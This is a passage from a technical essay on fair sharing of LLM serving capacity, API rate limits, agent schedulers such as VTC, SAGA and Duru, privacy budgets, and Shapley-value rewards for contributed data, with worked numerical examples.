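| Build | $1,000 | 5 million | 1.5 million |
| Scale | $200,000 | 10 million | 4 million |

Token limits are far from proportional to payment. A Scale customer may spend 400 times as much as a Start customer, but its limit is only five or eight times as high. The limits also favour customers who resend the same text, because text cached from an earlier request doesn't count. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute and 80% of its input cached can process 10 million.

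OpenAI moves an organisation up through its Build, Launch and Grow tiers as the organisation's total credit purchases pass certain thresholds. A customer's limit thus reflects all the credits it has ever bought. Customers who use Claude through AWS don't move up automatically, whereas Anthropic's direct customers do.

Both companies set limits for the whole organisation, so a customer gains no extra quota by creating more API keys. A second organisation would have its own limit, but it would first have to build up its own record of use or purchases. Anthropic may start newcomers on a lower tier, partly to prevent fraud.

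A customer's recent use also affects how much it can send. Anthropic restricts how far a customer's traffic can rise above its recent peak, even when the traffic is well below the customer's limit. OpenAI advises customers who already send a million input tokens a minute to grow by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that rate, reaching 10 million takes about an hour and a half. These rules protect the service from surges, but they also give busy customers an advantage over equally entitled ones who have been quiet. A customer expecting a busy afternoon therefore has some reason to send unnecessary requests in the morning, although it has to pay for them.

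Customers who need more certainty can pay for it. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the options large providers sell. Azure, Google and AWS all offer priority processing on shared machines, and Azure and Google also offer reserved throughput. Google and AWS give discounts to customers who accept slower or less reliable service. OpenAI suggests its reserved capacity to enterprise customers who often hit the restriction on growth.

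Reserved throughput gives its holder a claim to a fixed amount, as a creditor has. Priority, like DeepMind's first claim on Google's computing capacity, determines who goes first but not how much anyone gets.

### Dividing a quota within an organisation

An organisation has to divide its limit among its teams and programs. Anthropic gives the example of a customer that has a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute and caps one workspace at 30,000. The other workspaces can use the remaining 10,000 and anything the capped one leaves unused. The capped workspace cannot exceed 30,000, even if the others are idle.

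PayPal routes its employees' requests to more than 100 models through one gateway, which handles about 200 billion tokens a day. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway checks a person's current position in the company before applying restrictions and budgets. An employee's claim therefore depends on their position, and someone who moves to another department becomes subject to that department's rules.

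Programs that share a quota without coordination can cause one another to fail. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding assistants that shared one Anthropic API key. Three failed from connection errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens, although the service had enough capacity for all 11. According to the paper, starting the assistants five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

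Their remedy is a program that sits between the assistants and the provider. It limits how many requests are open at once, retries those that fail, puts urgent tasks first and gives every assistant a token budget. In tests on a simulated service, 72% to 100% of assistants failed without it when ten or more ran together, and at most 18% failed with it. But the budgets are fixed, so an assistant that uses up its own has to stop even if the others have tokens to spare.

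### How the Virtual Token Counter works

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, introduced the method on which later work builds. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), keeps a running total of what each client has received. It works as follows:

1. Every client's counter starts at zero.
2. A model processes many requests together in a batch. When the batch has room, the scheduler picks the waiting client with the lowest counter, takes its oldest request and charges the client for the input tokens. It repeats this until the next request no longer fits in memory.
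3. Whenever the model produces a token for a client, the scheduler adds the charge for an output token to that client's counter.
4. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, the scheduler lifts its counter to the lowest counter among the waiting clients, unless it is already higher.
5. If clients have unequal weights, the scheduler divides every charge by the client's weight.

Sheng and colleagues count an input token as one point and an output token as two, because a model can process input tokens all at once but has to produce output tokens one after another, which takes longer. They add the points for output as it appears because nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, a problem that older methods for sharing network links don't face.

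Suppose P, Q and R all send requests with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. Each request costs 2,000 points, which adds 2,000 to P's counter, 1,000 to Q's and 500 to R's. If the model handled one request at a time, with ties going to the earlier letter, it would serve P, Q, R, R, Q, R, R and then start again. This is the picking sequence that guarantees WEF1 for whole machines, because each counter is proportional to a client's turns divided by its weight.

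The lift in step 4 matters when a client has been idle. Suppose R is idle for an hour while P and Q use all 70,000 tokens a minute, and each token counts as one point. By the end of the hour, P's and Q's counters have both reached 1.4 million. Without the lift, R would return with a counter near zero and have to use 5.6 million tokens to catch up. That would take 80 minutes, during which P and Q would get nothing. With the lift, R goes straight back to 40,000 tokens a minute.

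R therefore cannot save up capacity it didn't use. That is reasonable if R is entitled to four sevenths of the capacity at any moment, but not if R has paid for a total amount over a month. NVIDIA's cluster scheduler does the opposite with spare capacity, favouring teams that have been waiting.

### How far apart two clients can drift

Sheng and colleagues proved that, for two clients with equal weights who both have requests waiting throughout some period, the difference in the service they receive is at most

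2 · max(a · L, b · M).

Here a and b are the amounts added to a client's counter for each input and output token, L is the longest input allowed, and M is the number of tokens that fit in the batch. The counters of waiting clients can differ by at most the maximum, because the scheduler always adds requests from the client with the lowest counter. A client's service over the period equals the rise in its counter, so the difference between two clients' service is at most the gap between their counters at the start plus the gap at the end, which gives the factor of 2.

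In the main tests M was 10,000 and b was 2, so the limit was 40,000 points. The limit stays the same however long the clients compete. With weights, the difference in service per unit of weight stays bounded, so weighted envy, measured in tokens, doesn't build up over time.

No scheduler could do much better than VTC without leaving memory idle or interrupting requests. If one client fills the batch and a second arrives a moment later, the second must wait for the first client's requests to finish. By then the first may have received b · M points of service, which is half of VTC's limit.

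To compare VTC with request limits, Sheng and colleagues replayed ten minutes of traffic from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out different models. They ran a small model on one GPU, with 27 clients sending 210 requests a minute between them:

| Scheduler | Tokens a second | Largest gap in service (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 777 | 760 |
| VTC | 779 | 368 |
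| Limit of 5 requests a minute per client | 340 | 144 |
| Limit of 20 | 694 | 447 |
| Limit of 30 | 747 | 694 |

The strictest limit gave the smallest gap, but only by turning away so many requests that the GPU did less than half as much work. Looser limits came closer to first come, first served on both measures. VTC halved the gap without reducing throughput.

In another test, four clients with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 all sent more requests than the server could handle, and the service they received closely followed those ratios.

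### Why equal tokens can be unfair to AI agents

Engineers who run model servers use "agent" to mean a program that calls a model repeatedly and uses tools between calls, such as a coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests and reads the results. A limit on individual calls can stop such a program halfway through a job, which leaves the user without an answer and wastes the tokens already used. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (Khan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studied a day of requests to 34 applications on Microsoft's Copilot platform and found that about 27% needed more than one call.

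The FairServe system restricts users only when the platform is overloaded, and lets a chain of calls finish once it has begun. It also measures service relative to an application's typical request. Five tokens count as half a request if the application's requests usually take ten tokens, but as a tenth if they usually take 50. Users of the second application therefore get more tokens before they count as equally served. This in effect weights applications by need, which the platform works out from past behaviour.

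Even when no call is interrupted, queueing delays add up for an agent whose calls each have to wait for the one before. If every call spends six seconds in the queue, someone with a single question waits six seconds, while a coding agent that makes 50 calls waits five minutes. VTC can add to this disadvantage. While an agent waits for a tool, other clients use the model and their counters rise. When the agent returns, VTC lifts its counter, which cancels most or all of the priority it would otherwise have gained by leaving capacity to them.

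Token counts are also a poor measure of the load a request creates. All requests in a batch advance together, so one with a very long context (the text the model takes into account) slows down the rest. Lee and colleagues kept the batch at 32 requests and lengthened every context from 3,840 to 122,880 tokens. Producing the next token took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long for two of their models. It took only 1.1 times as long for a third, which compresses its context, so a fixed charge per token cannot be right for all three.

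Memory makes this worse. A server caches its work on a context so that it doesn't have to repeat it on the next call, but the cache takes up scarce GPU memory while the agent is using a tool. If the server discards the cache, it has to redo the work. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *SAGA* that coding agents on one widely used system spent 38% of their time on such repeated work. If the server keeps the cache, there may not be room for another user's job. In a test by Lee and colleagues, keeping caches brought the typical job close to its fair-share speed but made the worst delays, measured relative to a fair share, about 60% longer.

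### SAGA: capacity for those who need it soonest

SAGA schedules whole tasks. It predicts an agent's next steps, keeps its cache for about as long as the current tool usually takes, and sends its calls back to the GPUs that hold the cache. To divide capacity among tenants (the customers who share the cluster), it gives each a score called the Agent Fair Share:

sum over the tenant's active tasks of (remaining work / time until the deadline).

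If work is measured in GPU-seconds, a tenant's score is the number of GPUs it needs to finish on time. Suppose P and Q each have 60 GPU-seconds of work left, but P has two minutes to finish and Q has 30 seconds. P's score is 0.5 and Q's is 2, so Q gets four times as much capacity. SAGA recalculates the scores every tenth of a second.

On 64 GPUs, tasks finished 1.64 times as fast on average under SAGA as under a recent version of the same widely used system with better caching. A typical coding task took 203 seconds instead of 352. In a test with ten tenants, SAGA met 99.2% of deadlines, compared with 67.3% for the standard system. The difference was largest for tenants with only occasional short tasks, who met 98.7% of deadlines instead of 43.2%. But the cluster completed about 30% fewer tasks a minute than it could have if it had ignored the speed of individual tasks.

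Most of the gain in speed comes from better use of caches. Coding tasks took 96% longer without the rule that sends calls back to the same GPUs, but only 8% longer without the fairness rule. Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee for completion times, which assumes that total demand doesn't exceed capacity. In the test, their ten tenants used about 80% of the cluster's peak throughput. Neither the theorem nor the test covers a serious shortage, when tenants would most need a fair rule.

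In a shortage, SAGA in effect divides capacity in proportion to claims, where a tenant's claim is the speed it needs, so a tenant can gain by exaggerating. If tenants could set their own deadlines, P could double its score by asking for its results in one minute instead of two.

### Duru: equal delay relative to a fair share

Lee and colleagues presented Duru in November 2026. It measures how far a job has fallen behind instead of predicting how much work the job still needs. This slowdown is the time the job's model calls take on the shared system, including waiting, divided by the time they would take alone. Time spent on tools doesn't count.

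Some slowdown is unavoidable when the system is busy, so Duru compares a job's slowdown with the slowdown equal sharing would produce. Suppose four jobs share one GPU and one of them would take ten minutes alone. With a quarter of the GPU, it should take 40 minutes. If it takes 60, its slowdown is 6 and its normalised slowdown is 6/4, or 1.5. A value of 1 means the job received its fair share, and a lower value means it received more.

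Duru updates this figure as a job runs and serves the job with the highest value first, both when it assigns jobs to GPUs and when each GPU chooses its next requests. If a job doesn't fit in memory, Duru lets a smaller one go ahead. But once a job waiting for a place reaches a value of 1, Duru makes room for it by pausing agents that are using tools. This keeps the benefits of caching for most jobs without letting a few wait indefinitely.

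Lee and colleagues tested Duru on recorded sessions from real coding agents, in 15 combinations of models, workloads and hardware. They measured the 99th percentile of normalised slowdown, which only the worst-served 1% of jobs exceed. Duru lowered it by an average of 44.4% (geometric mean), and by up to 79.5%, compared with a scheduler designed for throughput. Duru's throughput was between 91.8% and 127.4% of that scheduler's.

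The worst delays became longer in one combination, where sessions with a lot of new input per call slowed down every other request on the same GPU. Duru can change the order of jobs, but it can't stop them from interfering with each other once they run together.

### Does an agent gain by starting more agents?

A coding agent can split its work among sub-agents that call the model at the same time. If a scheduler counted each of them as a separate client, starting more would bring a larger share. Duru instead gives one equal share to each root job, meaning the original task together with all the sub-agents that come from it. If there are G GPUs and N root jobs, and k of a job's agents have requests open, each of those agents is due

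min(1, (G/N)/k) of a GPU.

With eight GPUs and four root jobs, each job is due two GPUs. A single agent can use only one GPU, so a job gains by starting a second agent. It gains nothing from a third, because the three agents would share the same two GPUs. Duru also counts useless work by sub-agents as service the job has received, so that work counts against the job.

Under this rule, an owner can instead gain by splitting a job. If the owner of one job submits it as five separate root jobs, there are eight jobs in total and the owner is due five GPUs rather than two. This is the false-identity problem with jobs in place of accounts. An owner might also keep a spare sub-agent in the queue while the job's main agent uses a tool. The job's entitlement would then keep growing during a pause that Duru normally ignores.

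VTC keeps one counter for each client, so if the client is a customer account, its sub-agents share that counter. SAGA adds up the remaining work of all of a tenant's tasks. Dividing a task into parts with the same deadline therefore does not change the tenant's claim, but adding tasks raises it.

| System | Who gets a share | How shares differ | Behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTC | Client | By any weights the operator sets | One client floods the server |
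| FairServe | User | By the application's typical token use | Some users send excessive requests |
| SAGA | Tenant | By remaining work and deadlines | Heavy, medium and light tenants |
| Duru | Root job | Equal shares only | Recorded agent sessions |

Only VTC can apply the weights of 1, 2 and 4 that P, Q and R have agreed on. FairServe and SAGA also treat clients unequally, but they calculate the differences themselves. None of the four was tested against clients that study the rule and adapt to it. The tests used flooding, which is a crude attack, and recorded sessions, which stay the same whatever the scheduler does. A developer's agents could try different deadlines, contexts and numbers of jobs until they found what gets them better service.

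In principle, Duru could combine its measure of delay with unequal claims. The operator would replace the equal share per root job with a weighted share per customer, and divide that share first among the customer's jobs and then among their sub-agents. With seven GPUs, P would be due one, Q two and R four, however many jobs each started. The operator would still need to know which jobs belong to which customer, and to test whether customers can gain by keeping spare requests in the queue.

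## Access to data

When R uses a GPU hour, P and Q cannot use it, but an operator can give each of the three developers a complete copy of the same data. Economists call such a resource non-rival. The definitions of WEF and WPROP assumed that no two bundles overlap, but they also apply clearly to copies.

### When everyone can have everything

Suppose the dataset is worth 70 to each of the three developers, and each receives a full copy. R's copy is then worth 17.5 to R per unit of R's weight, while P's copy is worth 70 to R per unit of P's weight. R therefore has strong weighted envy toward P, even though R already has the whole dataset.

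The operator can satisfy WEF only by withholding data. If R keeps the full dataset, Q can have at most half of its value and P at most a quarter. P then loses 52.5 and Q loses 35, and R gains nothing.

Full access for all satisfies WPROP, which requires only 10 for P, 20 for Q and 40 for R. MWNW selects full access whatever the weights, because each agent then gets its highest possible value.

With GPU hours, R's complaint about P makes sense because P has hours that R could use. Taking data away from P doesn't free up anything for R, so I think WEF is the wrong test for data that everyone can have. WEF1 doesn't help much, because its result depends on how the operator packages its files, which shouldn't decide what is fair. If the operator counts the dataset as one item, full access satisfies WEF1, because removing that item leaves P with nothing for R to envy. If the operator counts it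 as 100 equally valuable files, P still has 99 after losing one, and R's envy remains.

R may still object that it paid $4 million for what P got for $1 million. The developers can settle this with payments instead of withholding data. If the values are in money, P could pay R 40 and Q could pay R 10. P, Q and R would then end up with 30, 60 and 120, which satisfies WEF and leaves each better off than withholding would.

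### The value of being the only one

Giving both P and R full access to the data may leave R worse off if they compete. If R builds a product that depends on the data, R's copy may lose much of its value once P can build the same product.

The value of R's bundle then depends on what P and Q hold, which the standard definitions don't allow for. WEF becomes ambiguous, because R's value for P's bundle depends on whether P would keep a copy. WPROP and MWNW can still work if "the whole resource" means having exclusive access to the dataset.

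Suppose the dataset is worth 70 to a developer that has it alone, but only 30 to each if all three have it. Each record goes either to one developer or to everyone, and the value of a set of records is proportional to its size. Full access is now worth 30 to R, less than the 40 that WPROP requires. Under MWNW, everyone gets three quarters of the records and R alone gets the last quarter, so P and Q each end up with 22.5 and R with 40. If the shared dataset were worth at least 40 to each developer, full access would again satisfy both rules.

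Exclusivity therefore makes data scarce, so the weights start to matter. It also gives every developer a reason to exaggerate how much a rival's access would hurt. I would count harm from a rival's access only if the operator owes somebody exclusivity, for instance because R paid for an exclusive licence. If the three bought the dataset together, R has an interest in keeping P out but no claim to do so.

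### Privacy budgets

Data about people can be scarce even when nobody competes for it, because every use may reveal something about them. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, give the example of two statistics, the average salary of everyone in a dataset and the average salary of everyone except person 1234. Neither reveals anyone's salary on its own, but together they reveal person 1234's.

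Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and a less accurate result. Under the simplest accounting, the losses add up, so two queries with ε of 0.3 and 0.5 on the same data use 0.8 in total. The data's owner sets a limit on this total, called the privacy budget, and refuses further queries once it is used up. Unlike a GPU, which becomes free again when a job ends, a used privacy budget cannot be recovered.

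Luo and colleagues adapted dominant resource fairness, the rule for jobs that need several resources, to these budgets. Their scheduler, DPF, divides data into blocks, such as one day's records, and treats each block's budget as a separate resource. A job's dominant share is the largest fraction of any block's budget that it requests. DPF makes two changes to the original rule:

- It releases each budget gradually, so that early jobs cannot take everything. Each of the first N jobs to request a block unlocks 1/N of its budget.
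- It gives a job everything it requested or nothing, because a model trained with too little budget may be useless. Jobs with the smallest dominant share go first.

In their example, each new job unlocks one unit of budget in each of two blocks:

| New job's request | Available after it arrives | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First job: 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 1 | It waits |
| Second job: 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | It runs, leaving 1 and 1 |
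| Third job: 1.5 and 1 | 2 and 2 | The first job runs, leaving 1.5 and 0.5; the third waits |

The first and third jobs have equal dominant shares, so DPF compares their second-largest requests, and the first job wins with 0.5 against 1.

Luo and colleagues proved that any of the first N jobs runs immediately if it requests no more than 1/N of each block's budget. Misstating a job's needs also brings no advantage, because a job that requests too much may wait longer and one that requests too little cannot do its work.

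In a test with one block, three quarters of the jobs each needed 1% of the budget and the rest each needed 10%. DPF ran up to 100 jobs, compared with 28 for first come, first served and at most 38 for a scheduler that divided the budget evenly among waiting jobs. But DPF could reach 100 only by running no large jobs, because 100 small jobs use the entire budget.

DPF's successor, *DPack* (Tholoniat, Cidon and colleagues, 2022), gives up some fairness to run more jobs. On a workload modelled on Alibaba's, it ran 1.3 to 1.7 times as many jobs as DPF. But it ran only 60% of the jobs that requested no more than their fair share, while DPF ran 90%.

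DPF also compares jobs rather than the developers behind them. *DPBalance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two developers who share two blocks, each with a budget of 1. The first developer has one job that needs 0.5 of the first block and 0.3 of the second, and another that needs 0.3 and 0.5. The second developer has one job that needs 0.4 and 0.3, and another that needs 0.3 and 0.3. DPF runs both of the second developer's jobs, which leaves too little for either of the first's, although one job from each would have fitted. The scheduler proposed in the paper adds up each developer's requests before comparing developers.

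### Dividing a privacy budget by weight

These schedulers start from equal claims. Zhang and He (2023), in *DProvDB*, instead give each analyst a privilege level from 1 to 10, which can serve as a weight. Suppose P, Q and R have levels of 1, 2 and 4 and the total budget is 0.7. Zhang and He consider two ways to set individual limits:

| Limit | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level divided by the sum of all levels | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
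| Level divided by the highest level | 0.175 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The limits in the second row add up to 1.225, but the developers can still use them without exceeding the total. If all three ask the same question, the system computes one answer for R and adds more noise to it for Q and P. The extra noise reveals nothing new about the data, so developers who compare answers learn no more than R already knew.

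This works only if their questions overlap. If P and Q use their full limits on different questions before R arrives, they spend a total of 0.525, which leaves R only 0.175 for a new question.

In the second row, Q gets half of what R gets and P gets a quarter, as under WEF for copied data. Here, however, the withholding may protect the people in the dataset, because Zhang and He's levels can reflect trust, and outsiders then get noisier answers. If the levels reflect only payment, this reason for withholding is much weaker.

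*Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy* (Pujol, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method in which each analyst divides its weighted part of the budget among its questions. When several analysts ask the same question, the system pools the budget they assigned to it and answers once, which gives each of them a less noisy answer. If P, Q and R each ask only one question, and it is the same one, P's answer has one seventh of the noise it would have had alone, Q's has two sevenths and R's has four sevenths.

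Pooling analysts' budgets to minimize total error can leave an analyst worse off than working alone. In one of Pujol and colleagues' examples, three equally entitled analysts study deaths in 11 age groups. Two want the count for each group, and the third, Carol, wants only the total. With separate budgets, the expected squared error is 198 for each of the first two and 18 for Carol. A system that minimizes total error brings all three to 22, which is worse for Carol. Under Pujol and colleagues' method, no analyst does worse than they would alone, and a newcomer never makes an existing member's answers less accurate, because the newcomer brings its own budget.

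An operator might prefer to give each developer a separate privacy budget. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a system that gives each analyst one, assuming that analysts don't collude. In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that separate budgets can leak more than their guarantees allow even without collusion, for example when new data depends on what several analysts have already learned. They recommend a limit on what all parties learn in total, but an attacker can use false identities to exhaust it. On the web, one malicious site could send a visitor through many domains that each use part of the visitor's budget. To prevent this, they cap how many new domains can draw on the budget after each user action, and a draft web standard for measuring advertising has adopted the cap.

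### Paying for data with better models

A developer's contribution can give it a claim, but the number of records it supplies is a poor measure of that contribution. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures what each party adds. It is the average improvement in the result when that party joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join.

Suppose a model trained on data from P, Q and R scores 60 points above a basic one. P's records add 20 points whoever else takes part. Q's records add 40 on their own, but R's records duplicate half of that contribution, so R adds 20 if it joins before Q and nothing if it joins after. The Shapley value weights the two orders equally, so R's is 10. Q adds 40 if it joins before R and 20 if after, so its Shapley value is 30.

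| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records contributed | 1 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| Points from own data alone | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Points of the model received as a reward | 40 | 60 | 20 |

An operator could use the Shapley values as weights. It would then divide 70 node-hours into about 23.3, 35 and 11.7, compared with 10, 50 and 10 when weighting by record count. P would get twice as much as R for the same number of records, because P's are new.

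The reward can also be a model. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (2020) proposes giving better models to parties with larger Shapley values. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out that nobody would get the best model if each party's reward equalled its Shapley value. But models can be copied, so the rewards don't have to add up to 60. The last row of the table doubles every Shapley value, which gives Q the full model and the others weaker ones.

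Giving P and R the full model would hurt Q only if they compete with Q. Withholding it can still be useful, unlike the withholding that WEF required, because developers choose how much data to contribute. If everyone receives the full model regardless, R may keep its best records to itself. A graded reward gives R a reason to share them, but the scale in the table is too harsh to attract R, which could reach 20 points alone.

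The same incentive can harm the people whose data is shared. *Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when one party accepted weaker privacy protection for its data, its Shapley value rose and other parties' values fell. A developer could therefore receive a larger reward by protecting its users' privacy less.

### One owner under several names

Paying Shapley values in money also rewards false identities. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example with two parties, A and B, whose datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each party has a Shapley value of 1/2. A then splits its dataset between two accounts, and the model needs both parts as well as B's data. The three accounts are interchangeable, so each gets 1/3, and A gets 2/3 in total.

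The proof needs little more than this example. A rule that pays every account its exact Shapley value must pay A 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it, so no such rule can make splitting unprofitable in all cases. In general, if n parties are all indispensable and one of them splits into k accounts, its payment grows by a factor of

nk/(n + k − 1).

If P, Q and R were all indispensable, R could double its payment from 1/3 to 2/3 by using four accounts. An operator that starts with fixed weights can divide R's weight among R's accounts, but this rule calculates the weights from the accounts.

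A data holder can also gain by copying its dataset. If A and B hold identical datasets, either of which is enough, each gets 1/2. If A submits its dataset under two names, each of the three copies gets 1/3, so A again gets 2/3.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy groups similar records and calculates Shapley values for the groups instead of the accounts. In a test with eight data providers, a provider that submitted copies under false names raised its payment by 74% under the ordinary Shapley value. With grouping, it earned 4% less than it would have by submitting honestly. But splitting a dataset into three parts with no records in common still raised its payment by about 61%, because nothing in the records linked the accounts. A looser similarity test made this worse by grouping records from unrelated providers, and only knowing who owned each account removed the gain.

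Another option is the Banzhaf value, which treats every group of the other parties as equally likely. In the two-party example, A gets 1/2 with one or two accounts and only 3/8 with three. But Banzhaf values don't always add up to the total value. With three accounts for A and one for B, they add up to only half of it, so the operator would have to keep the rest or rescale the payments. Rescaling can make splitting profitable again.

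Rewarding contributors with models may weaken their incentive to split into several accounts. In the two-party example, A and B each receive the full model whether or not A splits, and a second copy is worth nothing to A. This protection is less certain when contributors receive weaker models, because a developer with several accounts might combine those models into a better one.
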